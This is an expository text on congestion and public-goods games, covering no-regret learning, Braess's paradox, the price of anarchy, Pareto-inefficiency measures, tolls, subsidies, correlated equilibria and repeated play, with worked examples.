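Computer scientists often assume only that players have no regret, instead of assuming a particular learning rule. A player's regret is their total cost minus the lowest total cost they could have had by making the same choice in every round. An algorithm is no-regret if the average regret per round goes to zero or below, whatever the other players do. Many common algorithms have this property, including multiplicative weights update with step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate.

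Piliouras and colleagues prove that some no-regret algorithms play strictly dominated strategies in every round. In their example, Ann and Ben again choose between two identical roads, each with a delay equal to its number of users. Either of them can also add a pointless detour, which increases their own delay by, say, 0.2. Taking a road with the detour is strictly dominated by taking the same road without it.

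Suppose that Ann takes the first road on odd days and the second on even days, Ben does the reverse, and both always add the detour. Each has a cost of 1.2 a day. If Ann had taken the first road every day without the detour, she would have shared it with Ben half the time, and her average cost would have been 1.5. No other fixed choice would have done better than what she did either, so she has no regret. She could have saved 0.2 a day by alternating roads without the detour, but regret is measured only against making the same choice every day.

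The proof uses algorithms designed to work together. Each contains a prearranged sequence of moves and a list of the costs it should observe. It follows the sequence as long as the costs match, and switches permanently to an ordinary no-regret algorithm if they differ. Neither algorithm needs to know the other player's costs, but both must start with matching sequences. The theorem therefore shows that the no-regret condition is too weak to exclude dominated strategies, but it gives no reason to expect people who learn independently to play them. Under the replicator dynamics, the detour would die out exponentially.

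The example also needs more than two strategies. In the irrigation game, a farmer who had never contributed would have gained 2 dollars for each contribution made, so under any no-regret algorithm the share of rounds in which the farmer contributes must fall to zero. In the two-road game, each time a driver takes the slow road, the driver's regret for not always taking the fast road grows by the number of other drivers on the slow road. The share of rounds in which two or more drivers take the slow road must therefore fall to zero, but one driver can take it in every round, and Ann and Ben could take turns.

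A stricter condition, no swap regret, also requires that a player would not have gained by replacing one choice with another every time they made it. This rules out the detour and, in the long run, strictly dominated strategies. But it does not guarantee that play settles. Piliouras and colleagues construct six-player non-congestion games in which the replicator dynamics satisfies the condition but is chaotic from certain symmetric starting points.

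### Replies to the instability results

Defenders of worst-case analysis can reply that a bound on the cost of every equilibrium holds whichever one the players reach, so it does not require predicting where learning will lead. The wasteful equilibrium of the three-player game makes the bound pessimistic for most learners, but the bound is still correct. Tim Roughgarden showed that the usual proof for congestion games also bounds the average cost of all no-regret play, including play that never settles.

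The oscillating drivers do not contradict this, because their regret is high. When 10 and 90 per cent take the first road on alternate days and p = 1, the average delay per driver is 0.82. Someone who took the same road every day would have an average delay of 0.5. Drivers who follow the update rule have no way to notice this, but real commuters might.

The more serious difficulty is that the no-regret guarantees can take a very long time to become useful. Piliouras and colleagues estimate that, with m routes, costs of degree p and standard shrinking steps, regret takes on the order of m^(2p) rounds or more to fall to a small fraction of the equilibrium cost. For ten routes and p = 4, that is roughly 100 million days at one round a day. Chotibut and colleagues likewise find that play can be chaotic and costly for an arbitrarily long time before the bound takes effect.

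Another reply is that smaller steps restore convergence. On two identical roads, any a below 2^(p+1)/p makes the even split stable against small disturbances, and a = 2^p/p gives the fastest convergence near it. It also helps if drivers do not all reconsider at once. If only half reconsider each day, the limit on a doubles.

Piliouras and colleagues object that this requires knowledge drivers do not have. With N drivers and a cost of (number of users)^p, a is roughly εN^p, where ε is each driver's learning rate, so a rate that is safe in a small town would cause oscillation in a large city. This assumes that drivers respond to absolute delays. If they respond to percentage differences in travel time, a need not grow with the population. The same paper cites work by Bielawski and colleagues in which chaos persists among groups with different learning rates, so varying the rates is not a complete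 remedy either.

Whether learning converges can depend on the form of the update as well as its size. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) compares two versions of the multiplicative weights update. The exponential version multiplies the probability of a choice with cost C by (1 − ε)^C, and the linear version multiplies it by 1 − εC. The exponential version can cycle with only two players and two identical roads. The linear version converges to a Nash equilibrium in every congestion game if all probabilities start above zero and 1 − εC is always positive.

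In one of their examples, costs are half the number of users and ε is 1 − e⁻¹⁰, which is almost 1. If both players start with a probability of 0.9 of taking the first road, the exponential rule moves both probabilities to 0.14, while the linear rule moves them almost exactly to 0.5. But the linear rule requires 1 − εC to stay positive, which limits the learning rate. If costs can reach 1,000, ε must be below 0.001, so using the linear rule also requires some knowledge of the largest possible cost.

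Simulations suggest that learners can also stop short of an inefficient equilibrium without oscillating around it. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) simulates 200 commuters in a version of Braess's network with two starting points. Adding a link raises the equilibrium social cost from 300 to 400, while the optimum stays at 300. Each commuter keeps a running estimate of each route's cost, usually takes the route with the lowest estimate and sometimes tries another at random. When all commuters learned at the same rate, the social cost settled between 300 and 400. In the paper's model of the Amsterdam metro, where the equilibrium is optimal, commuters with equal learning rates eventually reached it.

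An algorithm can also reach an equilibrium that ordinary learning would leave. Michou and colleagues design one for the symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which all players randomise with the same probabilities. As the coin-tossing example showed, the potential is lowest there as long as all players use the same strategy, but it falls if their strategies diverge. The algorithm adds a penalty for differing from the players' average strategy, which each player estimates from the number of others on the roads they use. With a large enough penalty, the adjusted potential has a single minimum at the symmetric equilibrium. Play converges to it from any start, and the expected gain from deviating shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/3) after t rounds.

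As in Michou and colleagues' uniqueness theorem, costs must rise strictly with load. All players must also use the algorithm. Michou and colleagues give an example with two identical roads and an opponent who doesn't use the algorithm and always takes the first road. The best reply is always to take the second, at a cost of 1. With a penalty weight of 2, the algorithm ends up taking the first road half the time because the penalty favors resembling the opponent, and its average cost is 1.5.

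Even when Ann and Ben both follow the algorithm, they end up tossing coins at a total cost of 3, while ordinary learners would usually end up on separate roads at a total cost of 2. This disadvantage shrinks as the group grows. Chotibut and colleagues calculate that with an even number N of drivers on two such roads, the symmetric equilibrium costs 1 + 1/N times the optimum, or 1 per cent above the optimum for 100 drivers.

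## Measuring how much worse the equilibrium is

An equilibrium may have a higher social cost than necessary, and every player may also prefer another outcome. An analyst has to check these separately, because lowering the social cost often requires making some players worse off. In the irrigation game, however, if all four farmers contribute, the group's total rises from 0 to 88 dollars and each farmer gains 22.

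In the continuum version of the two-road game, an even split lowers the average travel time from 1 to 0.75 and leaves nobody worse off, so the equilibrium is Pareto-inferior. But the drivers can't all gain, because the fast road speeds up only if some of them take the slow one.

Suppose the slow road costs 1.1 instead of 1. The average cost is then lowest when 55 per cent of drivers take the fast road. At 0.7975, it is still about 20 per cent below the equilibrium cost of 1. But for a single trip, the equilibrium is no longer Pareto-inferior, because the 45 per cent on the slow road each have a cost of 1.1 instead of 1. The drivers on the fast road save 0.45 each, so they could compensate the others in full and keep most of the gain. If drivers took turns, all of them would gain over many trips.

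How unfair that arrangement seems depends on the comparison. When the social cost is lowest, either slow road takes twice as long as the fast road. Compared with the equilibrium, though, drivers on the slow road travel no longer if its travel time is 1, and 10 per cent longer if it is 1.1. *Average Unfairness in Routing Games* (2026) reviews both kinds of comparison and notes that the comparison with equilibrium is simple but can miss the unfairness that drivers experience.

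### Two networks in which everyone could gain

*Network Topology and the Efficiency of Equilibrium* (Milchtaich, 2006) gives two examples of strictly Pareto-inferior equilibria. One is Braess's paradox with the layout described earlier but different travel times. Each original route has a fast road, which takes 1 + 6x minutes when a share x of the drivers uses it, and a slow road, which takes 15 + 2x. The link between the midpoints of the two routes also takes 1 + 6x.

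The shortcut replaces a slow road, which takes at least 15 minutes, with the link and a second fast road, which together take at most 14, so it strictly dominates both original routes. Everyone takes the shortcut, and the trip takes 3 × 7 = 21 minutes. A driver who alone switched back to an original route would need 7 + 15 = 22 minutes. Without the link, half the drivers would take each original route, and the trip would take 4 + 16 = 20 minutes.

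Closing the link does not minimise social cost. If 45 per cent of drivers take the shortcut and the rest divide evenly between the original routes, the shortcut takes 14.4 minutes and each original route takes 20.9, for an average of just under 18. Everyone still does better than at the equilibrium, although most drivers save only six seconds. Drivers would not keep to this arrangement voluntarily, because those on the original routes could save more than six minutes by switching to the shortcut.

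Milchtaich's other example concerns weekend visitors to a seaside town with two beaches. Each visitor chooses a beach on Saturday and again on Sunday. If x is the share of visitors at a beach, the cost of a day there is 2x at the North Beach and 2 + x at the South Beach, which is farther away but larger. The cost is always at most 2 at the North Beach and at least 2 at the South Beach, so everyone goes north on both days, for a total cost of 4 each. If half the visitors went south on Saturday and the other half on Sunday, each would have a cost of 1 on one day and 2.5 on the other, or 3.5 in total.

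With a continuum of visitors, going south is only weakly dominated, because the first visitor to do so loses 2 on either beach. With a finite number of visitors, it is strictly dominated, because each visitor adds to the crowd. If there are n visitors and k of the others go south on a given day, a visitor who joins them loses (3k + 1)/n more than at the North Beach.

Visitors who go south cannot gain on a single day, just like drivers on the slow road. Over two days everyone can gain, because each visitor saves more on one day than they lose on the other. The example is in effect a road game with turn-taking built into the routes.

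The mean cost in this example can be less than 3.5, although Milchtaich states that it cannot. Suppose a third of the visitors go south only on Saturday, a third only on Sunday, and a third not at all. Those who go south once have a cost of 3.67 and the rest have a cost of 2.67, so the mean is 3.33, and everyone's cost is still less than 4. The lowest cost that all visitors can have at once is 3.5.

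### Which networks allow such losses

The layout of the network partly determines whether everyone could gain. Milchtaich considers networks with one origin and one destination. Such a network is series-parallel if one can build it from single roads by repeatedly joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. The beaches form a series-parallel network, with Saturday's two choices followed by Sunday's. Braess's network is not series-parallel, because the link between the midpoints cannot be added in either of these ways.

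Braess's paradox occurs when raising the cost of some roads lowers the equilibrium cost for everyone. Milchtaich proves that a network can have the paradox, for suitable cost functions, exactly when it is not series-parallel. Every such network contains Braess's five-road network, possibly with extra roads.

The proof that series-parallel networks are immune relies on the fact that, however drivers rearrange themselves, there is always a route on which every road is in use and carries at least as much traffic as before. Suppose some costs rise and drivers settle at a new equilibrium. No road on this route costs less than before, so the route costs at least as much as the old equilibrium did. All its roads are in use at the new equilibrium, so it is also one of the lowest-cost routes. The new equilibrium cost therefore cannot be lower than the old one.

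When the beach visitors take turns, the route with more traffic on every part is "south on both days", but nobody takes it, so its higher total cost affects nobody. This cannot happen if the routes are linearly independent, meaning that each includes at least one road no other route uses. Milchtaich proves that a strictly Pareto-inferior equilibrium is possible exactly when the routes are not linearly independent. At the beaches, each of the four choices (north or south on each day) is part of two routes, so no route has a part of its own.

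Parallel roads always have linearly independent routes, which explains why drivers in the two-road game cannot all gain. After any rearrangement, at least one road in use has at least as many drivers as before, and those drivers do no better than at equilibrium. The same holds if every driver must first cross a bridge. Adding a second pair of parallel roads after the first, however, makes the network like the beaches.

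If travel times also rise strictly with traffic, an equilibrium in a network with linearly independent routes is not even weakly Pareto-inferior, so nobody can gain without someone else losing. The two-road game is an exception only because the travel time on its slow road is fixed. If that road became even slightly slower with use, everyone who moved there would have a longer trip.

The analyst should apply the test as if every road were two-way, because the theorem treats roads that way and represents a one-way rule as a very high cost in the other direction. In Braess's network with a one-way link, each of the three available routes has a road of its own, yet everyone could still gain.

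These results assume a continuum of users with identical costs that never fall as traffic rises. If users' costs differ, the condition for a strictly Pareto-inferior equilibrium stays the same, but Braess's paradox becomes possible whenever the routes are not linearly independent. In the beach example, suppose half the visitors face a large charge for going north on Saturday and the other half face one for going north on Sunday. Each group then goes south on the day of its charge, and everyone's cost falls from 4 to 3.5.

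Even two parallel roads can have a strictly Pareto-inferior equilibrium when the number of players is finite and the players differ. Suppose Ann prefers one road and Ben prefers the other, but both care more about not sharing a road. If each is on the road the other prefers, neither can gain by switching alone, but both would gain by swapping. For a finite number of identical players, Ron Holzman and Nissan Law-Yone had already proved a result similar to Milchtaich's. Milchtaich leaves open what happens with several origins or destinations.

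Whether the equilibrium minimises social cost depends on the roads' cost functions as well as the network's layout. If every road has a cost of the form αx^β, with the same β throughout, the equilibrium minimises social cost in any network. An extra driver on such a road adds β + 1 times their own cost to the total, so the route with the lowest cost for the driver also adds the least to the total.

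### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced this ratio in 1999. In the continuum version of the two-road game, it is 1/0.75 = 4/3. It is also 4/3 with ten drivers, because the social cost is 100 in the worst equilibrium, where everyone takes the fast road, and 75 at the optimum.

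A related ratio, the price of stability, uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst. With ten drivers, the best equilibrium has one driver on the slow road and a total cost of 91, so the price of stability is 1.21. If the slow road costs 10.1 instead of 10, it is strictly dominated and only one equilibrium remains, so both ratios are 1.32. When the two ratios differ, the loss depends on which equilibrium the players reach.

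Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* that the price of anarchy in the continuum is at most 4/3 if every cost is affine, meaning it has the form ax + b with a and b nonnegative. The bound holds for networks of any size and layout, and two parallel roads are enough to reach it.

The bound has a short proof. Let xₑ be the traffic on road e at equilibrium and yₑ the traffic there at the optimum. At the equilibrium costs, no driver would save by switching to another route, so

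Σ cₑ(xₑ)xₑ ≤ Σ cₑ(xₑ)yₑ.

With affine costs, each term on the right equals cₑ(yₑ)yₑ + aₑ(xₑ − yₑ)yₑ. The product (xₑ − yₑ)yₑ is at most xₑ²/4 and bₑ is not negative, so aₑ(xₑ − yₑ)yₑ is at most a quarter of the road's equilibrium cost, cₑ(xₑ)xₑ. Summing over all roads gives C ≤ C* + C/4, and hence C ≤ (4/3)C*, where C is the social cost of the equilibrium and C* is the optimum.

Steeper cost functions can produce much larger losses. Suppose the fast road costs x¹⁰ and the slow one still costs 1. The fast road still weakly dominates, and everyone still incurs a cost of 1 at equilibrium. At the optimum, 21 per cent of the drivers take the slow road, which reduces the cost of the fast one to 1/11. The average cost falls to 0.28, so the price of anarchy is about 3.5. This ratio grows without limit as the exponent rises.

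With a finite number of players and affine costs, the bound is 5/2, as Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005), in *The price of anarchy of finite congestion games*, proved. The bound is higher because a player who switches to another road adds to its load. Let xₑ and yₑ now be the numbers of users. No player gains at equilibrium by switching to the route they would take at the optimum, where each road would have at most xₑ + 1 users. Adding this up over all players gives

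C ≤ Σ yₑcₑ(xₑ + 1).

For nonnegative integers x and y, y(x + 1) is at most (5/3)y² + (1/3)x². It follows that C ≤ (5/3)C* + (1/3)C, so C ≤ (5/2)C*.

The three-player game with wasteful routes reaches this bound, since the wasteful equilibrium has a social cost of 15 and the optimum has a social cost of 6. At the wasteful equilibrium, each u road has one user and each v road has two, compared with one each at the optimum. The inequality for x and y holds with equality in both cases. Learning moves away from the wasteful equilibrium, as shown earlier. The game's price of stability is 1, because everyone taking the efficient routes is also an equilibrium.

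The layout of the network matters more when the number of players is finite. In *Inefficiency of pure Nash equilibria in series-parallel network congestion games*, Hao and Michini summarise the results for players who share an origin and a destination and have affine costs. The worst possible ratio for pure equilibria is 5/2 in general networks, somewhere between 27/19 (about 1.42) and 2 in series-parallel networks, and 4/3 in extension-parallel networks, which are built by adding single roads in series or in parallel.

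The ratio also depends on what counts as social cost. Hao and Michini consider both the total cost and the highest cost to any player. Judged by the highest cost, the equilibrium of the two-road game is already optimal, because at least one driver always has a cost of 1. The average cost, however, is a third higher than necessary. Hao and Michini also cite a proof that in extension-parallel networks with identical players, every pure equilibrium minimises the highest cost.

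### Where the ratio misleads

A ratio of payoffs is meaningful only if the zero point of the payoff scale is meaningful. In the irrigation game, the equilibrium payoff is 0, so we cannot divide the best total by it. If we also count money that each farmer has in the bank, which the game does not affect, the ratio can take almost any value depending on the amount, as the table shows.

| Each farmer's other money | Total if nobody contributes | Total if all contribute | Best total divided by equilibrium total |
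|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88 | undefined |
| 10 | 40 | 128 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 400 | 488 | 1.22 |

In every row, contributing costs a farmer a net 2 dollars and universal contribution adds 88 dollars, and only the ratio changes. Similarly, if every driver in the continuum version of the two-road game also has to walk for 1 unit of time at the end of the trip, the price of anarchy falls from 1.33 to 2/1.75 = 1.14, although nobody has a reason to drive differently.

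The bounds of 4/3 and 5/2 also depend on the zero point, because they require that b is not negative. Piliouras and colleagues prove that without this condition the ratio is unbounded for a finite number of players, even if every cost is affine and positive at every load that can occur. They give the example of a shared machine that needs one second for each task and another second to reset between tasks. One user waits 1 second, two wait 3 and three wait 5. The wait for x users is 2x − 1 seconds, so b is −1. The formula gives a negative cost only when the machine has no users, so nobody experiences that cost.

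When b is not negative, a second user can at most double the cost of a resource, but there is no such limit if b can be negative. Suppose Ann and Ben choose between two identical roads, each of which costs ε² for a lone driver and ε each for two, where ε is a small positive number. It is an equilibrium for both to choose by tossing a coin. Their average cost is then (ε + ε²)/2 each, while taking separate roads would cost them ε² each. For ε = 0.01, the equilibrium cost is 50.5 times as high, and this ratio grows without limit as ε shrinks.

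Since learners usually leave the coin-toss equilibrium, Piliouras and colleagues also construct a game in which the bad equilibrium is strict. Two players each choose A or B. If they make the same choice, each has a cost of w + 1. If the first player chooses A and the second B, each has a cost of w, and if they choose the other way round, each has a cost of 1. Both outcomes with different choices are strict equilibria, so the ratio of the worse equilibrium's cost to the better one's is w, which can be arbitrarily large.

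Another measure is the social cost averaged over the equilibria that learning reaches from random starting points. In this game, that average is at most twice the optimal cost. But Piliouras and colleagues show that subtracting a constant from the costs can also make the ratio of this average to the optimum arbitrarily large, without changing how anyone learns.

The classical bounds are still correct. A road takes some time to drive even when it is nearly empty, so a measured travel time often satisfies the condition. But if an analyst fits a straight line to data from busy periods, the line may have a negative b. The theorem then does not apply, even though the line may be accurate for all the traffic that occurs.

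A bound can also be too loose to be informative. Suppose the two identical roads cost 1 for a lone driver and 2 for each of two drivers. The worst outcome, with both drivers on the same road, has a total cost of 4, which is twice the optimum of 2. Every outcome therefore meets the 5/2 guarantee, including one in which Ann and Ben always share a road at a cost of 2 each. Either could guarantee an average cost of 1.5 by tossing a coin to choose a road, whatever the other did. Piliouras and colleagues prove that with more players this shortfall can be arbitrarily large.

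In *Quantifying Inefficiency*, Gonczarowski and Segev (2024) propose a measure that does not need a zero point for payoffs. For each person, they take the range of payoffs over all Pareto-efficient outcomes, including lotteries, and use its width as the unit for that person's gains and losses. An outcome's inefficiency is the gap between its total payoff and the highest possible total, both in these units, divided by the number of people. They prove that, apart from the choice of a common unit, this is the only measure that satisfies six conditions, such as treating everyone alike and assigning zero inefficiency to some feasible outcome.

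In the irrigation game, the efficient outcomes are those where all four farmers contribute, those where only one withholds, and lotteries between them. Kim's payoff ranges from 14 to 24 dollars over these outcomes, so her unit is 10 dollars. She and the other farmers each get 22 dollars less at the equilibrium than when everyone contributes, so the inefficiency is 2.2. In the original two-road game, the efficient outcomes put Ann and Ben on different roads, and each driver's cost ranges from 1 to 2. When both take the fast road at the equilibrium, their average cost is 0.5 higher, so the inefficiency is 0.5.

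Adding a constant to anyone's payoffs or changing their units doesn't affect these figures. The disadvantage is that each person's range counts equally, so a driver with a few seconds at stake has as much weight as one with an hour. If everyone's payoffs are already in minutes, an analyst may prefer to use the minutes directly.

### Measuring how much everyone could gain

The price of anarchy also combines losses that everyone could avoid with losses that some players can avoid only at others' expense. *Non-Cooperative Scheduling of Multiple Bag-of-Task Applications* (2007) questions its use as a measure of Pareto inefficiency, because an equilibrium can be Pareto-efficient without minimising total cost. The paper proposes measuring the equilibrium's distance from the whole set of Pareto-efficient outcomes rather than from a single optimum.

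*Pareto efficiency and approximate pareto efficiency in routing and load balancing games* (Aumann and Dombb, 2010) develops a measure of how much worse an equilibrium is than other outcomes. *On the quality and complexity of Pareto equilibria* (Epstein and Kleiman, 2011) describes it as the smallest factor by which any player's cost improves in moving to another outcome, with that outcome chosen to make the smallest improvement as large as possible. A factor of 1 means that the players cannot all gain. If every player has the same cost at equilibrium, the factor is that cost divided by the lowest cost that everyone can have at once.

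The next table compares this factor with the price of anarchy for the continuum games discussed so far. The "simple Braess network" is the one from the opening section, with costs of 1 and x.

| Game | Equilibrium cost | Lowest average cost | Price of anarchy | Lowest cost for everyone at once | Aumann and Dombb's factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two roads, slow road costs 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 1 | 1 |
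| Two roads, slow road costs 1.1 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Simple Braess network | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| Milchtaich's Braess network | 21 | 17.98 | 1.17 | 20 | 1.05 |
| Two beaches | 4 | 3.33 | 1.20 | 3.5 | 1.14 |

The two-road game and the simple Braess network have the same price of anarchy, but every driver could do better than at equilibrium only in the Braess network. In Milchtaich's networks, the average cost could fall below the lowest cost that everyone can have at once, because minimizing the average requires some people to have higher costs than others.

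Aumann and Dombb's factor is the same for the first two rows, although nobody loses from the best arrangement in the first and 45 per cent of drivers lose in the second. Epstein and Kleiman show why this difference matters with an example much like Ann and Ben's game. The players are two computing jobs, each of which can run on a slow machine or on one twice as fast. The jobs take as long as Ann and Ben do on the corresponding roads, whether both use the fast machine or one moves to the slow one. Aumann and Dombb had proved that equilibria on machines of this kind are never strictly Pareto-inferior, so their factor is 1, yet one job could finish sooner without delaying the other. Epstein and Kleiman argue that because society rarely finds a change that everyone prefers, it is also important to ask whether some could gain without harming the rest.

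The factor is a ratio, so it also depends on the zero point. If all drivers in Milchtaich's Braess network first had to spend ten minutes on a common road, the factor would fall from 21/20 to 31/30. But it would remain above 1, because adding the same constant to every outcome does not change whether everyone could gain.

Losses reported as differences don't depend on where zero is set. In Milchtaich's Braess network, the average trip is 3 minutes longer than necessary, and all drivers could simultaneously save 1 minute each. In the irrigation game, both figures are 22 dollars per farmer. In the continuum version of the two-road game, the average loss is 0.25 units of time, but the drivers can't all save time simultaneously.

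## Changing the game so that cooperation pays

An authority, or the players themselves, can reduce these losses by changing d(k), the private gain from not cooperating when k others cooperate. The size of the change needed depends on the type of dominance. In the two-road game with ten drivers, d(0) is zero, so even a tiny reward for taking the slow road removes the worst equilibrium. For the four farmers, d(k) is 2 dollars whatever the others do, so a reward of less than 2 dollars has no effect.

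### Tolls

Suppose each of the ten drivers must pay a toll worth τ units of travel time to use the fast road. Then d(k) = k − τ, and an outcome with m drivers on the slow road is a pure equilibrium if τ lies between m − 1 and m. The social cost in the table excludes the toll, because the money only passes from the drivers to the road authority.

| Toll | Drivers on the slow road at a pure equilibrium | Social cost |
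|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 100 or 91 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 91 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 79 |
| 4.5 | 5 | 75 |
| 6.5 | 7 | 79 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 100 |

With a toll of 4.5, drivers split evenly between the roads in every pure equilibrium, which gives the lowest possible social cost. Each driver on the fast road bears 5 + 4.5 = 9.5, and each driver on the slow road bears 10. Everyone bore 10 when all ten used the fast road, so nobody is worse off even before the authority returns the revenue. If it divides the 22.5 units equally among the drivers, the costs fall to 7.25 and 7.75.

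The right toll reflects the delay that a driver causes to others, as Pigou's argument for a tax implies. A driver who joins four others on the fast road delays them by 4 units in total, and one who joins five delays them by 5, so any toll strictly between 4 and 5 produces the even split. The authority could instead charge a variable toll of x − 1 when x drivers use the fast road. That gives d(k) = k − (9 − k) = 2k − 9, which again changes sign between k = 4 and k = 5. When a driver switches roads under this toll, their own cost changes by exactly as much as the social cost, and the authority does not need to know how long the slow road takes.

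A fixed toll fails if the authority gets its level badly wrong. At a toll of 9.5, all ten drivers take the slow road and the social cost is as high as with no toll. Even at 4.5, there is an equilibrium in which every driver chooses a road by tossing a coin, with an expected social cost of 77.5, although drivers who learn separately usually leave equilibria of this kind.

The result that nobody loses from the toll of 4.5 depends on the slow road taking exactly 10 units. If it takes 12 instead, the fast road strictly dominates, and the best division puts four drivers on the slow road, at a social cost of 84. The authority charges 6 and divides the revenue equally, so each driver who pays gets back a tenth of their own toll and the effective charge is 5.4. This makes d(k) = 2 + k − 5.4, and four drivers take the slow road. Before the authority returns any money, every driver bears a cost of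 12, up from 10 without a toll. Returning the 36 units of revenue lowers this to 8.4, so whether drivers gain from the toll depends on what happens to the revenue.

### Subsidies

If each farmer who contributes to the canal receives s dollars, d(k) falls from 2 to 2 − s. Any payment above 2 dollars makes contributing strictly dominant. At exactly 2 dollars, the farmers are indifferent and every outcome is an equilibrium.

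Suppose each contributor receives 3 dollars, funded by a flat tax of 3 dollars per farmer. Farmers owe the tax whether or not they contribute, so d(k) stays at −1. All four contribute, the tax raises the 12 dollars needed for the payments, and each farmer ends up with the full 22 dollars.

The payment needed to make contributing dominant depends on how the tax is set. If the irrigation association collects only what it has to pay out, each farmer covers a quarter of every payment, including their own. A payment is then worth only three quarters of its face value to the farmer who receives it, so it must exceed 2.67 dollars. A payment of 2.50 dollars would be enough with a fixed tax but not with this one.

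A subsidy can have the same effect on the roads as a toll. Paying each driver on the slow road 4.5, funded by a flat tax of 2.25 per driver, gives final costs of 7.25 and 7.75, the same as under the toll when the authority returns the revenue. The effects differ if people can choose whether to travel, because a subsidy encourages travel and a toll discourages it.

Subsidies also require somebody to check contributions, because a farmer who can claim the 3 dollars without paying for the canal keeps the 10 dollars as well. The tax must be compulsory. A farmer who could avoid it and still receive water would do so, and funding the subsidy would become another public-goods problem.

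### A shared signal

Ann and Ben can do better without any payments if they let a coin toss decide who takes which road. On heads, Ann takes the slow road and Ben takes the fast one, and on tails they swap. Each then has an average cost of 1.5, compared with 2 when both always take the fast road. Neither driver gains by ignoring the coin, because both ways of splitting up are equilibria.

This scheme is a correlated equilibrium, a concept that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A chance device recommends a choice to each player, and no player gains by disobeying, given what the recommendation reveals about the others. If μ is the probability of each set of recommendations, then for every player i, every recommended choice a and every alternative b,

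Σ μ(a, s₋ᵢ)·[cᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) − cᵢ(b, s₋ᵢ)] ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over the recommendations s₋ᵢ that the others might have received. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which one player's recommendation reveals nothing about the others'.

The condition shows why no correlated equilibrium recommends a strictly dominated strategy. If b strictly dominates a, the term in square brackets is positive for every s₋ᵢ, so the sum can be zero only if the device never recommends a. For Kim, the term is always 2 dollars, so she would gain by ignoring advice to contribute, however much she learned about her neighbours from a signal.

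On the roads, the condition allows only a little cooperation. For a driver whom the device sends to the slow road, the term in square brackets is the number of other drivers there, so it must be zero in every case that can occur. With ten drivers, a signal can therefore send at most one of them to the slow road each day, perhaps in rotation, which reduces the social cost from 100 to 91. Reducing it to 75 requires changing the costs as well.

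Mistakes undermine the scheme, just as they undermine the equilibria in which Ann and Ben take different roads. A small toll of 0.1 on the fast road solves this, because Ann then strictly prefers to obey as long as Ben disobeys less than 10 per cent of the time. The toll makes the slow road worth taking when the other driver is on the fast one, and the coin toss determines whose turn it is to take it.

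Signals can achieve more in games where several players randomise. Rudov and colleagues prove that in almost every game, for any Nash equilibrium in which three or more players randomise, some correlated equilibrium has a higher total payoff. The reason is easiest to see when each of n players randomises between two choices. There are then at most 2n obedience conditions, so a correlated equilibrium that is not an average of others can give positive probability to at most 2n + 1 outcomes. When the players randomise independently, all 2ⁿ outcomes can occur. For three players that is 8 outcomes against a limit of 7, so the Nash equilibrium must be an average of other correlated equilibria. At least one of these has a higher total payoff than the Nash equilibrium, unless they all have the same total.

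A higher total payoff might still leave some players worse off. Rudov and colleagues prove that, in almost every game, all n players can gain at once if at least 8 + log₂ n of them randomise. In a group of 1,000, that is 18 players.

They also work out the best scheme for a large population in which taking part gives a payoff of 8θ(1 − θ) − 1 when a share θ takes part, and staying out gives 0. Taking part is worthwhile only if between about 15 and 85 per cent do so. As the population grows, the payoffs in every Nash equilibrium approach zero, because people keep joining or leaving until nothing remains to be gained. A mediator can do better by telling everyone to stay out with probability 0.23, and otherwise telling a random 65 per cent to take part. Those who take part get 0.83. Those told to stay out don't know whether anybody else is taking part. If they joined anyway, they would lose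 1 if nobody else had joined and gain 0.83 otherwise, which averages to zero. The average payoff under the scheme is 0.41, compared with 0.55 if people would follow any order.

This calculation sets the payoff from staying out to zero. In a public-goods game, people who stay out also benefit from others' contributions, so an analyst has to include this benefit before choosing a scheme.

### Repeated play

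The farmers may face the same decision every season. Suppose each of them contributes as long as everyone has always contributed, and stops for good once anybody has not. A farmer who withholds gains 2 dollars this season and loses 22 dollars in every later one. Let δ be the discount factor, the value this season of one dollar next season, including any chance that there will be no next season. Contributing is at least as good if

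2 ≤ 22δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 1/12.

Repetition leaves d(k) at 2 within each season, so contributing is still strictly dominated in the one-season game, but withholding now brings a loss in later seasons. In the repeated game, a strategy is a plan for responding to what others have done, and always withholding doesn't dominate a plan that keeps the neighbours contributing. The threat to stop contributing is credible because each farmer does best to stop once everyone else has.

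If the farmers know which season will be the last, the scheme fails. Nobody contributes in the last season, so a farmer has nothing to lose by withholding in the one before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier season. A single mistake also ends cooperation permanently. If each farmer accidentally fails to contribute 1 per cent of the time, this happens after about 25 seasons on average. Under a milder plan, the farmers stop contributing for only one season after a failure, then resume. This requires a discount factor of at least 1/11, barely more than before, and each accident interrupts cooperation for a single season.

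The repeated game also has many other equilibria. In one, nobody ever contributes, just as in a single season. In another, Kim never contributes and the other three always do, but all three will stop if any of them withholds. Each of the three gets 14 dollars a season while Kim gets 24, and they have no reason to withhold if δ is at least 1/8. So even farmers patient enough to sustain full contribution still need a way to settle on it.

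Suppose the ten drivers split into two groups of five that alternate between the roads, and everyone returns to the fast road permanently if anyone breaks the pattern. A driver whose turn it is on the slow road can save 4 by breaking it, so the pattern holds only if δ is at least 0.55. Daily commuters can easily meet that condition, but detecting who broke the pattern is harder.

Berliant (2023), in *Daily Commuting*, analyses this problem for a continuum of commuters. If almost all of them can observe each person's past choices, a version of the folk theorem applies. Sufficiently patient commuters can sustain any outcome in which everyone does better, by a fixed margin, than under the worst punishment the others could impose. If nobody can observe anyone else's past choices, each day's outcome must be an equilibrium of the single-day game.

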